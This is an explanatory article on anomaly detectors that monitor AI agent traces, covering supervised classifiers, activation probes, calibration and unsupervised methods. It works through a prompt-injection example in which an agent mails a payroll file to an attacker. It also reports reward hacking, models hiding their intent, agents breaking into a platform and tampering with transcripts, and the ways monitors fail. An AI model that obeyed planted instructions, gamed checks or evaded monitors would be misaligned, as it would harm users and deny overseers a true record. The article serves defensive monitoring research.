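# Anomaly detection for monitoring the outputs of AI agents: supervised and unsupervised detectors and how they fail

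## What a monitor reads and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection is the search for patterns in data that depart from expected behaviour. Banks use it to find stolen cards, and network operators use it to find break-ins. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began applying it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a mail client, a browser or a command shell. An agent can follow instructions that an outsider has planted in material it encounters, or pass a task's check without doing the task, and people don't have time to read every session. An operator can therefore run a second system, the monitor, which reads the record of each session, gives it a score and raises an alarm when the score is high. The monitor contains one or more detectors. Supervised detectors learn from sessions that people have marked harmful or harmless. Unsupervised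 detectors learn only what ordinary sessions look like. Other detectors are language models that follow written instructions.

For example, an office agent might have access to a company's mail, files and bank account. An employee asks it to pay the printing firm's June invoice and tell a colleague, Dana, once it's paid. The agent makes five tool calls.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
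| 1 | search_mail | "printing invoice June" | One message found |
| 2 | read_mail | That message | An invoice for £420 and, below it, a line telling AI assistants to mail the latest payroll file to an outside address |
| 3 | send_payment | £420 to the printing firm | Paid |
| 4 | send_mail | The outside address, payroll file attached | Sent |
| 5 | send_mail | Dana, "The invoice is paid" | Sent |

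The agent went wrong at step 4, where it obeyed an instruction that somebody had planted in the mail. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and a session in which it succeeds is a hijack. The employee still gets a paid invoice and a message to Dana. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, labels each step as benign, injection point, hijacked, or failed injection, where the agent refuses. The session above would be labelled benign, injection point, benign, hijacked, benign, a pattern called delayed execution. This is harder to catch than a full hijack, in which the agent serves the attacker from the injection onwards. A simple statistical classifier using surface features found 88.0% of the full hijacks but only 23.1% of the delayed ones.

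The record of a session is its trace. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it as a sequence of steps,

τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), with sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ),

where aₜ is the name of the tool, uₜ the arguments and oₜ the result that came back. In the example m is 5, and u₄ holds the outside address and the attachment. The notation of Pinjari and Saint-Germain adds the user's request, some facts about the user's world (identity, organisation, contacts) and the thought that the agent writes before each call. A detector is a function f that turns a trace into a number, f(τ), and the monitor raises an alarm when f(τ) ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold.

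When a monitor scores an agent's actions matters as much as how it scores them. Abbasi and colleagues score each session once, after it ends, and an alarm sends the session to an analyst. By then, the payroll file has already been sent. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that works while the agent runs and halts it before step t+1 if step t looks wrong. That would prevent the message to Dana, but the file would still be sent. To stop the email itself, the monitor must score the call before the tool runs, when there is no result to read yet.

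### What a detector can read

Most detectors score an encoding of the record rather than the raw record, so information lost in the encoding can't affect the score. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models in log analysis, describes a common pipeline that splits the log into sessions, encodes each session as templates, embeddings or raw text, and then computes a score from the encoding.

The crudest encoding counts how often the agent called each tool. The session above becomes one search, one read, one payment and two outgoing emails. A session in which the agent sends one email to Dana and one to the accounts department gives the same counts, so a detector that uses only counts can't distinguish the two. Counts also omit the order of the calls. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence item by item, can use the order of the tool names, but the addresses are still missing from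 its input. Neither approach handles new tools well. In the version that Abbasi and colleagues built, the counts omit any tool absent from training, and the network receives every such tool as the same "unknown" token.

Behavioural features describe the shape of a session without naming its tools, so they carry over to new ones. Abbasi and colleagues used ten:

- the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, the ratio of distinct tools to calls, and the number of immediate repeats;
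- the count and the share of calls that look like writes;
- the largest and the average number of arguments;
- the longest and the average result, in characters.

These measures are rough. A call counted as a write if the tool's name contained one of fourteen keywords, such as "send", "delete" or "transfer", but the keywords caught only 44% of the tools that an AI annotator listed as changing something. The attacker also controls part of the evidence, because the text they plant sets the length of that result.

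Sentence embeddings keep more information. The detector's builder writes each step as text and passes it through a pretrained encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The encoder can also do this for a tool name that the detector hasn't seen before. But small differences that matter may nearly disappear. For example, an address one letter away from Dana's can have almost the same embedding as hers.

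Full text preserves everything, including the planted line, so a detector that reads results can flag a session because it contains an attack, even if the agent did not obey it. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on 4,987 recorded sessions in which the attack had failed, taken from AgentDojo, a public test environment for these attacks. A word-frequency detector trained on other AgentDojo sessions flagged 30.8% of them. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta in which a language model reads the request and the agent's calls but none of the results, flagged 21.2% with one underlying model and 6.3% with another. But because it leaves out the results, AlignmentCheck would read the payment at step 3 without the invoice, and could not detect a change in the account number between them.

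Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and some traces include it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this text as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. At step 4, the agent might state that the mail contained an instruction to forward the file. But the reasoning is good evidence only as long as models keep writing down what drives them. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent.

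Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, are not in the trace. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) discusses a detector called MindGuard, which builds a graph from the model's attention patterns (roughly, how much each word draws on earlier ones) and detects poisoned tools with 94–99% average precision. MindGuard needs access to the model's internals, which a company using a model through a provider's interface does not have. Related work that Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite measures how far a model's internal state shifts after it reads a poisoned passage. Such a shift is a sign that the passage influenced the model, but only the trace can show whether a harmful call followed.

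### Single, contextual and collective anomalies

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal definition. Let p⁺ be the probability density of normal behaviour. An anomaly is any observation x for which p⁺(x) is at or below a small cut-off, and a natural anomaly score is −log p⁺(x), which grows as the observation becomes less likely. Nobody knows p⁺ for an office agent, so a detector has to estimate it, or at least the boundary of its dense region. The definition doesn't mention harm, so an unusual session may be innocent.

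A point anomaly is a single step that stands out on its own. For example, an office agent that has never touched the backups might call a tool that deletes them.

Step 4 of the invoice session, by contrast, is anomalous only because of its context. Mailing the payroll file to an outside address is routine when the personnel department asks the agent to send it to the payroll bureau, but wrong in a session about a printing bill. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) call this a contextual anomaly in their widely used survey, *Anomaly Detection*. Their example is a temperature of 35°F, which is normal in winter and odd in summer. In the formal definition, p⁺(x) becomes p⁺(x | context). A detector cannot find the anomaly without access to the context, which here is the employee's request.

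A collective anomaly is a sequence of steps that is anomalous as a whole, even though each step would pass on its own. For example, an agent might look up four hundred customer records one at a time and then upload a file. Chandola and colleagues give an example from computer security in which a buffer overflow is followed by a remote login and a file transfer. That sequence is anomalous, but the same events also occur separately elsewhere in the log without being anomalous. Agents often produce harmless-looking collective anomalies. *TrajAD* lists endless loops and redundant actions among the common faults, and these waste effort even when each action is plausible in context.

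Ruff and colleagues also distinguish anomalies in surface features from anomalies in meaning, a distinction that applies across these types. A picture of a dog among pictures of cats is anomalous mainly in meaning, because its pixels can be closer to those of some cat picture than pictures of two cat breeds are to each other. Simple features can reveal a surface anomaly in an agent's output, such as an argument in the wrong format. A well-formed email to the wrong person is anomalous only in meaning, so catching it depends on an encoding that captures meaning.

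### What the training data contain

Suppose the company has kept 10,000 traces from its office agent. If someone has labeled each trace harmful or harmless, a detector can learn to tell the two groups apart. Labeling takes a lot of work and requires judgment. Abbasi and colleagues label an attack that the agent resisted as harmless, but a security team that wants to know who is attacking it might not. Using a language model to check the labels is also risky. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did this and found that hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks, fooled the model. Ruff and colleagues describe a more basic problem with labeled examples. Because anything that is not normal is an anomaly, the known anomalies seldom represent all the rest.

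If the company has no harmful examples but can vouch that all 10,000 traces are harmless, a detector can learn what ordinary traces look like and score new ones by how far they differ. This approach is called one-class classification or novelty detection. The hard part is being sure that every trace is harmless, and Ruff and colleagues consider data that are confidently known to be all normal rare in practice. A developer can rule out hijacks by running the agent in a test environment with no attacker present, but the agent can still cheat on its task without being prompted to.

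Most logs are in a worse state, since nobody has read them and some of the sessions may be harmful. Ruff and colleagues model such data as a mixture,

P = (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻,

where P⁺ is the distribution of normal cases, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the contamination rate. With η at 0.02, 200 of the company's 10,000 traces are bad. A detector fitted to them can still work if the bad ones are scattered. The documentation of a popular software library, scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, explains that in this situation the anomalies cannot form a dense cluster, because the available methods look for them in sparse regions. Two hundred hijacks with two hundred different aims might meet that condition. Two hundred sessions in which the agent took the same forbidden shortcut probably would not, and the detector would learn the shortcut as one more ordinary habit. Clean training data remove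 this particular problem: a new cluster of bad sessions is then detectable so long as it lies where normal data were thin.

Inconsistent use of the term "semisupervised" obscures these differences. Chandola and colleagues use it for training on normal data alone, as does scikit-learn. Ruff and colleagues find that usage confusing and reserve the term for training on a large unlabelled collection with a few labelled examples added. A detector trained without any examples marked harmful may have learned from vetted sessions or from raw logs, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing which.

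### Signatures and profiles

Computer security faced the same choice decades earlier. *A Historical Perspective*, a book chapter on intrusion detection, begins its timeline with a 1980 technical report by James P. Anderson. Anderson wrote that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of its users' activity, could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype of the Intrusion Detection Expert System, the first system to combine statistical and rule-based techniques. The following year, Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her model kept a profile of each user's past activity and reported departures from it, and a separate set of rules dealt with known misuse.

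A signature system stores the patterns of known attacks, so it misses any attack for which nobody has written a pattern. A profile system flags departures from usual behaviour, so it can catch a new attack but can also flag an employee who works late for the first time. Supervised detectors developed from signature systems, though a trained model can generalise somewhat beyond its labelled examples, and unsupervised detectors developed from profile systems.

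The closest precursor to agent monitoring is probably the analysis of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start a process. Chandola and colleagues describe traces built from an alphabet of 183 such calls in one version of the SunOS system, where the combination of calls reveals an intrusion. Researchers in that field preferred methods that learn from normal traces, because they usually had those and lacked labelled intrusions. Agent traces are less uniform, because their steps include free text in the arguments and results, and what counts as normal changes with every request.

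### Counting hits and false alarms

Testing a detector takes sessions whose true status is known and a fixed threshold. On AgentDrift, the recurrent network of Abbasi and colleagues, which read tool names in order together with the ten behavioural features, flagged 68.2% of the attacked sessions and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Over 10,000 sessions of which 200 are harmful, those rates would give these counts:

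| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 136 | 64 | 200 |
| Harmless | 441 | 9,359 | 9,800 |
| Total | 577 | 9,423 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 2%. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, here 136 out of 200, or 68%. The other 64 are misses. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags, here 441 out of 9,800, or 4.5%. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless test sessions, and a different mix would give a different rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 136 out of 577, or about 24%. An analyst who reviewed every alarm would open roughly three harmless sessions for every harmful one.

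Writing π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Recall and the false-alarm rate each use one row of the table, so they stay the same if only the proportion of harmful sessions changes. Precision uses both rows and falls as harmful sessions become rarer.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on θ. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues set their threshold before testing so that it caught 80% of the attacked training sessions, and it caught 68% of the attacked sessions in new data. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as θ changes, and the area under it, AUROC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session scores above a randomly chosen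 harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The network used for the table has an AUROC of 0.936, yet about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

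## Detectors trained on labelled examples

The recurrent network in that example is a supervised detector. To build one, a company first collects traces and labels each one y = 1 if it is harmful or y = 0 if it is harmless. It sets aside some traces for choosing between versions of the detector and others for the final test. Choosing between versions also requires labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes this requirement for the supervised detectors that score well when labelled failures are plentiful.

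An encoding then turns each trace into a list of numbers x, and the detector turns x into a number ŷ between 0 and 1. The simplest detector of this kind is logistic regression,

ŷ = σ(β·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Larger detectors replace the weighted sum, β·x, with a neural network, but they usually map its output to that range in the same way.

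Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, which is commonly class-weighted cross-entropy. Over N traces it is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ w₊ yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ) ].

For a harmful trace only the first term counts, and for a harmless one only the second. Before weighting, a harmful session with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The weight w₊ makes up for a shortage of harmful examples. If 200 of the company's 10,000 traces are harmful, an unweighted detector can reach a low error by giving every session a score of 0.02, which does nothing to separate harmful sessions from harmless ones. Setting w₊ to 49, the ratio of harmless to harmful traces, gives the two groups equal total weight.

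### Where the labels come from

Real incidents are the most faithful examples, but they are scarce and slow to label. For the Who&When dataset, described by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, experts spent about 85 hours marking the decisive error in 184 logs of failed agent runs, or nearly half an hour per log. A larger collection, MAST, has more than 1,600 annotated traces sorted into 14 kinds of failure, according to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). *OpenClawBench* (2026) also starts from real agent sessions and labels the anomaly, its location and its type. All such collections over-represent failures that somebody noticed. For example, if the company never found out about the payroll file in the invoice session, that trace would enter the training data as a harmless example.

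Researchers can also make a model misbehave by instructing it to, planting an attack for it to find, or writing the opening of a harmful reply and letting the model continue. This gives them as many examples as they want, but the examples contain traces of the set-up, which a detector can learn instead of the misbehaviour. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested detectors that read a model's internal state, some of them at the end of such harmful openings. As its title suggests, these detectors could be responding to the situation the researchers had built and not to what the model was about to do. Planted attacks have a similar weakness. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) points out that AgentDojo, the public test environment, uses one attacker account per application. A detector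 trained there can improve its score by memorising a single bank account or email address.

A third method is to insert a fault into a correct trace. Nobody then has to label the trace separately, because whoever inserted the fault knows where it is. However, the detector may learn to recognise how the faults were made instead of learning to recognise faults in general. Sessions invented from scratch carry the same risk. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, wrote every session in AgentDrift to a pattern that fixed the labels in advance. Each session was set in an invented world, made up of a user, an organisation and a contact list, and these worlds turned out to correlate with the labels. On the test data used for the DriftNet detector described below, guessing whether a session was attacked from its world alone was 86.9% accurate, against 55.0% for always giving the more common answer.

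Detectors trained on synthetic text can work on real data. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, detectors trained this way to recognise conversations where serious harm was possible averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data.

Some labels will be wrong whatever their source, and the effect depends on the pattern of the mistakes. If annotators miss one harmful session in ten at random, the detector's scores fall somewhat but mostly keep their order, whereas if they miss every delayed hijack, the detector learns that delayed hijacks are harmless. Mistakes also do more damage when harm is rare. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the company's 9,800 harmless traces as harmful, they add 98 false examples to the 200 real ones. A third of the "harmful" group is then harmless, and w₊ magnifies the effect of each false example. Dataset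 builders therefore try to estimate their error, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did for its MALT dataset of agent transcripts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain audited about 1,200 AgentDrift sessions by hand and estimated that 99.6% of the labels were correct. An error of 0.4% is small in a collection where 44% of sessions are attacked, but in a log where only 0.2% of sessions are harmful, it would produce twice as many wrong labels as there are harmful sessions.

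### TrajAD and the corruption of correct traces

*TrajAD* (February 2026) gets all its faulty examples by spoiling good traces. It started with 37,625 expert traces from AgentBank, a public collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical environments. A language model checked the logic of each trace and passed 34,436. *TrajAD* then made a faulty copy of each of these using a procedure called perturb-and-complete.

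The procedure picks a step, preferably in the middle of the trace, and inserts one of three kinds of fault:

- a failure, such as a flawed thought, the wrong tool or an invalid parameter;
- an inefficiency, such as a loop or detour that doesn't change the outcome;
- an unwarranted continuation, in which the task has become impossible or is already finished and the agent carries on anyway.

A strong language model then writes the rest of the session so that it follows from the fault. In the invoice session, for example, the procedure might change the payment at step 3 from £420 to £4,200, and the language model would then write a continuation in which the agent tells Dana that all was well. The label would be "anomaly, step 3". The procedure succeeded on 31,742 traces, which together with their originals make a collection of 63,484 sessions, half of them anomalous. When people reviewed a sample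 of 500, they agreed with the assigned kind of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its assigned location in 94.5%.

The detector is Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, further trained to read a trace and write a short report giving a verdict and the first faulty step. Training again minimises cross-entropy, this time over the words of the correct report:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

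where X is the trace with its instructions and yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of one) of the report. To save computing power, the builders froze the model's original weights W₀ and learned only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes (W₀ + BA)x. In use, the detector reads the trace so far at fixed intervals. If it finds a fault at step l, the system restores the state from before that step and the agent tries again. That works for an edited file but not for a payment.

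The builders compared the result with general-purpose models that received instructions but no training for the task. The F1 scores in the table combine precision and recall into one figure, averaged over normal and anomalous traces.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fault located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
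| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The very large gap in the last column probably overstates the difference in skill. To count as having located a fault, a model had to name the exact step and describe the error in words that overlapped enough with a reference text. The builders added the second condition because models could reach about 71.5% on location while often guessing the step. A program judged the overlap by comparing strings of characters, and only the trained model had seen how the reference texts were worded. The improvement of about 11 points in F1 doesn't have this problem. The paper also concludes that general-purpose models fail at the task regardless of their size, but the largest one it tested had eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

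F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 training traces and fell to the 81.8% in the table with the full set. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the full set reached 79.0%.

The builders also trained the detector on four domains and tested it on the fifth, simulated-physical tasks. F1 was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when training included that domain, but the share of faults located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The F1 result is encouraging about new tasks, though the same procedure had made the faults in every domain. In each faulty trace, a language model also rewrote everything after the fault, so the detector may partly have learned to detect the change of author.

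### DriftNet and the labelling of every step

Describing a hijack like the one in the invoice session takes two step numbers, because the planted instruction arrived at step 2 and the agent obeyed it at step 4. The company needs the first to know which mail to distrust and the second to know what damage to repair. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) therefore trains a detector to output both the probability that the agent acted on an injection somewhere in the session and one of the four AgentDrift labels for each step.

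DriftNet embeds each step, including the agent's thought, as 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the email addresses and links in the agent's arguments, mainly whether they are outside the user's known contacts and organisation. These four numbers can distinguish addresses whose embeddings are almost the same. They would all be zero at step 2 of the invoice session, because the agent has only read the planted line. The outside address would change them at step 4.

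A small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, then reads the whole sequence and lets each step draw on the steps before and after it. The two outputs share this network and train together on

L = L_session + L_step,

where both terms are class-weighted cross-entropies. The weights in the second term vary widely. Ordinary steps make up 73% of the data and get a weight of 0.08, while resisted injections make up 2% and get 2.81. Without the weights, the network would lose almost nothing by ignoring resisted injections. Only 1.8 million parameters need training, about two thousand times fewer than Qwen3-4B has.

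On 1,722 test sessions whose task templates didn't appear in training, DriftNet flagged 763 of the 775 hijacked sessions and 14 of the 947 others. Those 14 included 6 of the 204 hard negatives and none of the 218 sessions in which the agent had resisted an attack. DriftNet also identified the exact injection step in 98.7% of hijacked sessions. A logistic regression trained on the same sessions, using six surface features such as the number of outside recipients and of suspicious keywords, caught 57.9% of the hijacks. On delayed hijacks, where a detector has to connect an action with something the agent read several steps earlier, DriftNet caught 93.2% and the regression caught 17.1%.

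Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all twelve misses. In eleven of them, the hijacked action stayed inside the system, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, so the four contact features showed no sign of it. In nine, the result labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. Those nine misses are at least partly due to faults in the data that no text-reading detector could have overcome.

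Company names and addresses in the text could have contributed to DriftNet's high scores by helping it guess the session label, because the invented worlds correlate closely with that label. They couldn't have helped it identify which step was the injection point, so its results on the step labels are stronger evidence. One model wrote all the sessions, which are only 3 to 11 steps long. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not test DriftNet on real traffic.

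### Probes on a model's activations

A supervised detector can also read the agent's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe it, the builder runs labelled texts through the model and records a list of numbers xⱼ for each token j at one layer, usually in the middle. The simplest probe scores a text of n tokens by

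f = (1/n) Σⱼ β·xⱼ,

and passes f + b through σ as in logistic regression. Training finds β and b by minimising the same cross-entropy. Averaging over tokens suits short texts better than long ones, because one harmful passage in a long session hardly moves the mean. Kramár and colleagues obtained better results on long inputs by letting the highest-scoring tokens decide.

A probe adds only a few multiplications, because it uses activations the model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best did about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the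 monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Both teams were looking for people misusing a model, which is easier to label than an agent going wrong halfway through a task.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector to read an agent's trace and recognise reward hacking, in which the agent passes a task's check without doing the task. The detector cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much per session as a language model acting as judge, and its AUROC was nearly the same (0.947 against 0.951). With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest sessions, the detector caught 83% of the cheating and the judge caught 71%. But the detector relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning, and its AUROC dropped to 0.62 when the researchers removed that reasoning.

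That account may not always be available or honest. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working out how to cheat on an evaluation, and models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, uses this incident to argue for reading activations. Goodfire examined three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of sessions. It defines reward hacking broadly, with examples that include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution.

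The training data for Goodfire's signal were simple synthetic code examples. The method, called difference in means, averages the activations for examples with the behaviour and for examples without it, then subtracts:

d = mean(x | cheating) − mean(x | honest).

A new activation x gets the score d·x, which is large when x points in the cheating direction. To check what d represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts with the highest scores. One was about computers designed to do well in speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another described a program that hid information in an image for its own later use. Neither resembles a coding exercise, so it is less likely that the signal only tracks a quirk of the training examples. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models reading the agent's reasoning had missed, and that they generalized well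 beyond their training data. The probes can run while the agent works. Goodfire considers a second language model too slow and expensive for this, and mentions that one recent Anthropic investigation involved 481 million transcripts.

Probes need access to the model's internals, and they may be unnecessary where a program can check for cheating directly. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes the second point based on experiments with a very small model.

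### Teaching a detector which differences matter

Emailing the payroll file to an outside payroll bureau may be as unusual as emailing it to a stranger. Labels are valuable because a detector can learn from them to treat the two emails differently. But a detector uses any difference that separates its two groups of examples, which may not be the one its builder intended.

Kale and Vishwanath tested probes that detect planted instructions, using six open models in AgentDojo. In the usual training data, the harmful examples are the moments just after an agent has read a planted instruction, and the harmless ones are other moments in the same attacked sessions. The two groups therefore also differ in text length and position in the conversation. A logistic regression given only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.97–1.00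 for the probes.

The researchers then built three types of harmless cases that share these features with an attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. The third type contains an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. At the default threshold of 0.5, the usual probes flagged most cases of each type. The next table compares classifiers that differ only in their training data. The figures are medians over the six models, for applications that appeared in training.

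| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Training on clean twins mainly made the probe ignore position, and training on look-alikes mainly made it ignore formatting. False alarms on harmless instructions also fell, although no probe had trained on such instructions. The full version, which added attacks without formatting and more ordinary moments, raised fewer false alarms without missing more attacks. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications, it caught a median 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained on the usual data. Results were more mixed in applications absent from training.

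A detector can score highly by reacting to superficial features of the examples. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe for attacks displayed on an agent's screen that had an AUROC of 0.998. Follow-up checks showed that this score was consistent with the probe reacting to the amount of text or the template of the overlay, regardless of what the text said.

### From a score to a probability

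Training sets usually contain far more harm than real traffic does. Half of the TrajAD collection is anomalous, for example. This inflates the scores, and Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let Λ(x) be the number of times more likely the encoding x is among harmful sessions than among harmless ones. If πₜ is the harmful share of the training set, a well-fitted detector gives odds of

ŷ / (1 − ŷ) = w₊ · πₜ / (1 − πₜ) · Λ(x).

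In use, where the base rate is π, the odds should be π / (1 − π) · Λ(x). Dividing one by the other removes Λ(x):

true odds = ŷ / (1 − ŷ) × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [w₊ πₜ / (1 − πₜ)].

If a detector is trained without class weights on a set in which half the sessions are harmful, the last bracket equals 1, and a score of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If 0.2% of real sessions are harmful, the corrected odds are 19 × 0.002 / 0.998, or about 0.038, and the probability is 0.038 / 1.038, or about 3.7%. The session is much more suspicious than average but still very likely harmless. The detector would have to output 0.998 for the odds to be even.

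Class weights have the same effect as a balanced training set. DriftNet's training data were 44% harmful and its w₊ was 1.27, which makes the last bracket equal to 1. For the company whose traces were 2% harmful, a w₊ of 49 does the same, even though those traces had a realistic mix. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. It also matters little where the behaviour is common. At the lower end of Goodfire's range, with reward hacking in half of all sessions, a score of 0.95 from a balanced detector would mean a 95% probability of reward hacking.

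The formula assumes that harmful and harmless sessions each look the same in use as they did in training, and that the detector's original confidence was justified. DriftNet was often confident when it was wrong. Of its 14 false alarms, 12 had scores above 0.99, and 11 of its 12 misses had scores below 0.12. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend recalibrating the scores on sessions held back from training before using them to rank alarms.

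## Detectors that learn only what is ordinary

A company that has just deployed an agent has no record of that agent doing harm, so it has little to train a supervised detector on. It soon has plenty of ordinary sessions, though, and an unsupervised detector can be trained on those alone. The company can also use ordinary sessions to choose the threshold θ. If it sets θ at the 99th percentile of the scores on sessions held back from training, the detector will flag about 1% of harmless sessions, as long as ordinary behaviour stays the same. But the company can't estimate recall this way, because ordinary sessions don't show how a harmful one would score.

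### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a detector reads two features of a session, the number of tool calls and the total length of the results. A simple measure of distance would express each feature in standard deviations from its mean, square the two numbers and add them. But the features rise and fall together, because more calls usually bring back more text. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For a session with encoding x, its square is

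D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the ordinary sessions and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For two features with correlation ρ, measured as z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their means, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Let ρ be 0.8. A session that is two standard deviations high on both features has

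D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 ≈ 4.4,

while one that is two high on calls and two low on text has

D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40.

The simple measure gives 8 for both sessions. The session at 4.4 is long but otherwise ordinary. The session at 40 made many calls that returned almost nothing, as an agent might if it were guessing passwords or retrying a tool that was down.

If ordinary sessions follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, D²/2 differs from the anomaly score −log p⁺(x) only by a constant, so the two rank sessions identically. About 11% of ordinary sessions would then have a D² of 4.4 or more, and about two in a billion would reach 40. Counts of tool calls are seldom Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold from held-out sessions than from the Gaussian distribution.

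The method is hard to use with high-dimensional encodings. For an embedding of 768 numbers, Σ has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, and with fewer sessions than features it has no inverse. The method also assumes a single centre. If an agent does two very different jobs, a session halfway between them can get a low anomaly score even though no ordinary session was like it. The local outlier factor, a related method, avoids this by comparing the density of sessions around a given session with the density around its nearest neighbours.

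### Isolation forests and autoencoders

An isolation forest, a method from 2008, needs neither a mean nor a covariance matrix. It relies on the fact that unusual points are easy to separate from the rest:

1. Draw a random sample of m sessions.
2. Pick a feature at random, pick a value at random between the lowest and highest in the sample, and divide the sample at that value.
3. Divide each part again in the same way until every session is alone.
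4. Repeat with new samples to build a few hundred such trees.

A new session x follows the splits down each tree, and its path length h(x) is the number of splits it passes. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(m)), with c(m) = 2H(m − 1) − 2(m − 1)/m,

where E[h(x)] is the average over the trees and H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The term c(m) is the path length to expect in a tree of that size, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. A session that ends up alone after 4 splits on average scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. Because the features are picked at random, the method suits a short list of informative ones. With hundreds of numbers, most splits fall on features that have nothing to do with the anomaly.

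An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. An encoder compresses x into a few numbers and a decoder expands them into a copy, x̂. Training on ordinary sessions minimises the reconstruction error

f(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

and the same error then serves as the anomaly score. The middle layer has room only for the regularities that most ordinary sessions share, so a session that breaks them should come out badly copied.

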